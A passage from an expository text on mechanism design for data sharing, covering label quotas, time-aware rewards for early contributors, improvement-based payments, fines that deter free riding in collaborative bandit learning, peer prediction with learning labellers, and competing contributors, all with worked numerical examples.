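A longer series doesn't fix a quota's other weaknesses. If the true split is 60/40 and the buyer insists on 70/30, about a tenth of the labels will still be wrong. A quota also gives labellers no reason to look at the data. Even when the true split is 70/30, a labeller who assigns 70 "clean" and 30 "faulty" labels at random meets the quota and gets only about 58 right.

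The most serious weakness appears if the two review costs are swapped, perhaps because a review that finds a fault brings a penalty. The supplier then saves 2 each time it sends in a clean batch in place of a faulty one, so it hides its faults and still meets the quota. Jackson and Sonnenschein's main theorem assumes that nobody's payoff depends on facts only someone else knows, but a label buyer's payoff does depend on such facts. They say in a footnote that a nearly truthful equilibrium still exists without this assumption, but the swapped costs are a counterexample. A data buyer therefore has to check that contributors wouldn't gain by exchanging one label for another.

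Payments are subject to the same condition. With the original costs, the buyer could drop the quota and pay 2 for every batch labelled faulty. That more than covers the review of a faulty batch but not of a clean one, so the supplier is honest without any record of past reports. With the swapped costs, the payment would have to be at least 3 and at most 1, so no payment works. Doval and Smolin (2026), in *Calibrated Mechanism Design*, prove a general version for an infinitely patient agent. A designer with a record can punish reports whose frequencies look wrong, but if the designer can also use money, the record doesn't make any additional allocations possible. The quota is cheaper for the buyer, since payments in the example would cost 60 per 100 batches.

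Repeated dealings also let contributors learn what the designer is hiding. In Doval and Smolin's example, a seller knows whether demand is high or low. It gives an item away when demand is low and charges 1.5 when demand is high. The item is worth at most 1 to the buyer, who accepts this pricing because it is fair on average. But after one purchase at 1.5, the buyer knows that demand is high and never comes back. A data buyer that adjusts its prices using private information would reveal that information in the same way.

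### Rewarding early contributors

Contributors to a shared project may wait to see whether it succeeds before they join. Chen, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Time-Aware Fairness in Data Sharing*, argue that those who join early deserve more, because they take a greater risk and encourage the others. They set out eight conditions for a fair reward, which amount to the following:

- No reward is negative or worth less than the party's own data.
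- Among parties that join at the same time, equally useful data earns equal rewards and more useful data earns more.
- Data that improves nobody's model earns nothing, however early it arrives.
- If the model is worthless without either of two parties, those two earn the same whenever they join.
- Joining earlier never lowers a party's reward. It raises the reward if the party's data is worth more in combination with earlier data than separately.

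Dividing each party's Shapley value by one more than its joining time can break the first condition. Suppose two parties have data worth 0.2 each alone and 1 together, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5. If one joins at time 0 and the other at time 4, the latecomer's 0.5 is divided by 5, leaving it 0.1, which is less than the 0.2 it would have alone.

Chen and colleagues offer two rules that meet all eight conditions. One calculates rewards separately for each time interval and takes a weighted average. The latecomer gets 0.2 for each of the four intervals it missed and 0.5 for the fifth, which averages 0.26 with equal weights. The other rule multiplies the gain from cooperation, here 0.6, by e^(−γt), where t is when the last party involved joined and γ is a number the designer chooses. With γ = 0.5 and t = 4, the latecomer gets 0.2 + 0.3e^(−2), or about 0.24.

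Under both rules, the party that joined at the start gets exactly the same reward as the latecomer. It had nobody to cooperate with while it waited, so the delay reduces both parties' rewards equally. An early party earns more than an equally useful latecomer only if others also joined early. The rules therefore offer only a weak reward to the first party to join, which takes the greatest risk.

The tests used three parties and delayed one of them. On a synthetic dataset, the delayed party had slightly more valuable data than the second party and much more valuable data than the third. Its reward fell below the second party's once it was two or three intervals late, depending on the settings, but never fell below the third's. On images of handwritten digits, the calculated rewards fell with delay as intended, but the models that parties actually received didn't always get worse. The tests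 confirm how the formulas behave, but no party chose when to join, so they don't show that the rewards would make anyone join sooner.

Chen and colleagues also accept the data without checking whether it is genuine. Their third condition denies a reward for useless data, but not for fabricated data that happens to score well. Early data is the hardest to check against other contributors' data, because little of that has arrived yet. A bonus for speed would therefore be safer if the designer paid it after later data had arrived.

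Paying for improvements is a simpler way to reward contributors according to when they arrive. *Incentives for Federated Learning* (Liu and Wei, 2020) describes a market in which contributors submit models one after another, and each earns their model's score minus the previous model's score. If scores go from 0.70 to 0.80 to 0.85, the payments are 0.10 and 0.05. A copy of an earlier model earns nothing. Because the payments add up to the last score minus the first, the designer's budget is limited however many people take part.

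The designer must also collect payment when a score falls, as with bonuses for a rising reputation score. The version described here also needs correct labels to calculate the scores, although Liu and Wei extend the scoring to cases without them.

### Sharing the results of trials

Some data comes from trying things that may turn out badly. Hospitals testing treatments, for example, all want to know the results, but each would prefer that the others try the doubtful treatments.

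*Collaborative Learning under Strategic Behavior* (Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) models this with M agents that face the same bandit problem. The average reward of each option depends on its d known features and on d unknown weights, which the agents estimate from noisy results. An agent's regret is the total reward it misses by not always choosing the best option. A coordinator never sees the agents' choices or rewards, but from time to time it collects their estimates and sends each agent a summary of the others' results.

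A free rider always chooses what currently looks best and relies on the others to explore. Its own results are then less informative, so its estimate is noisier, which gives the coordinator a way to detect it:

1. The agents agree to a rule that changes their choices only after each collection. The coordinator can therefore work out which options an honest agent would have tried since the last one.
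2. It compares the agent's estimate with one based on the others' newest results, which it hasn't yet sent to that agent.
3. It rescales the difference so that each of its d components, z, has a standard normal distribution if everyone is honest. If the agent has explored too little, at least one component has a variance above 1.
4. It fines the agent the average over the components of

√(2π)|z|e^(z²/2)/(1 + z²)^(1+c) − 1/c,

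where c is a positive number that the coordinator chooses.

The normal distribution contains the factor e^(−z²/2), which cancels the rapidly growing part of the fine. The rest averages 1/c, so an honest agent's expected fine is zero. If the variance is even slightly above 1, the distribution falls too slowly to cancel that growth, and the expected fine is infinite. Honest exploration is therefore a Nash equilibrium.

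In this equilibrium the agents share the exploration equally. Over T steps, each of the M agents has regret of order d√(T/M), ignoring logarithmic factors, compared with d√T for an agent working alone. With 16 agents, each would have about a quarter of the regret it would have alone. Even fully cooperative agents couldn't reduce regret by more than this factor of √M.

Infinite fines are easier to write in a theorem than in a contract. With c = 1, the fine for one component grows like this:

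| z | Fine |
|---|---|
| 0 | −1 (a payment to the agent) |
| 1 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 5.8 |
| 4 | 102 |
| 5 | about 4,970 |

An honest agent's z is more than 4 away from zero about once in 16,000 draws, and its fine has infinite variance even though it averages zero. Any real contract would need to cap the fine, which would also make the expected fine for free riding finite. Whether that expected fine would still exceed the gain from free riding depends on the numbers, which the theorem doesn't cover.

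In simulations, including one based on film ratings, a free rider had less regret than the honest agents but did worse than them once the fines were added. The fines clearly distinguished a free rider from an honest agent when it did up to 75% of its share of the trials, but not reliably when it did 90% or more.

The coordinator also has to know how noisy the rewards are. If it underestimates the noise at all, an honest agent's expected fine becomes infinite as well. In simulations, honest agents' fines stayed low when the noise was 20% above the assumed level, probably because extreme values are rare in a short run. When the noise was 50% above that level, both honest agents and free riders paid large fines.

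Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove that no equilibrium involves free riding when data is collected only once. All the agents could still add the same error to their estimates without being fined, like the agents in the earlier example who all added 7 to their data. The proofs also assume that an agent knows only what the trials reveal about the weights. An agent with a good outside source could report an accurate estimate without running its share of the trials.

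### Contributors who learn, and contributors who compete

People who label data may try different approaches and repeat whatever has earned them the most. In *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*, Feng, Yu and Chen (2022) ask whether these people learn to label honestly.

In the payment rule they study, Alice and Bob answer yes or no about the same series of items. Alice earns 1 if her answer matches Bob's on the current item, and loses 1 if it matches Bob's answer to the previous item. The deduction means that always saying "yes" earns nothing on average. Suppose both see "yes" on 60% of items, both see "no" on 20%, and they see different things on the rest, split evenly. Alice's average pay per item is then:

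| Alice's approach | Bob is honest | Bob reverses every answer | Bob always says yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| honest | 0.22 | −0.22 | 0 |
| reverses every answer | −0.22 | 0.22 | 0 |
| always says yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Feng and colleagues first consider learners with no regret, meaning that in the long run they do as well on average as they would have with the best single approach. This doesn't guarantee honesty, because for any payment rule based on a fixed number of past rounds, Alice and Bob can agree beforehand on a series of answers that ignores the items and still leaves them with no regret.

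The result is better for people who choose according to how much each approach has earned them so far. If Alice and Bob favor the approach that has earned the most strongly enough, they will eventually either both be honest or both reverse every answer. Each honest answer makes honesty pay better for the other person, who then answers honestly more often, and reversal reinforces itself in the same way.

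The payments cannot distinguish these two outcomes. But if the designer knows that "yes" is correct about 70% of the time, a pair that answers "yes" 30% of the time has reversed its answers. In a larger group, some pairs may become honest while others reverse. The proof covers only questions with two possible answers. It guarantees convergence but gives no bound on how long it takes, so it could take longer than most labelling jobs last.

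*Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (2023) studies contributors who have a further reason to lie because they compete with each other. Suppose that in the audit example, spoiling a rival's model is worth 0.5 to the contributor on top of the 1 it gains by cheating. The designer must then catch 15.8% of cheats instead of 10.5%. If the contributor's honest work also helps its rivals enough to halve its own surplus, the required rate doubles to 31.6%.

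Punishments that make the shared model worse are also less effective among competitors, because the offender's rivals lose too. Giving a suspected liar a noisier version of the results avoids this, but a firm that can fall back on its own data then loses at most what the pool was worth to it, however false its submission. Because the harm to rivals who trust the pool can keep growing with the size of the lie, the designer would also have to limit how far any one submission can move the shared result.
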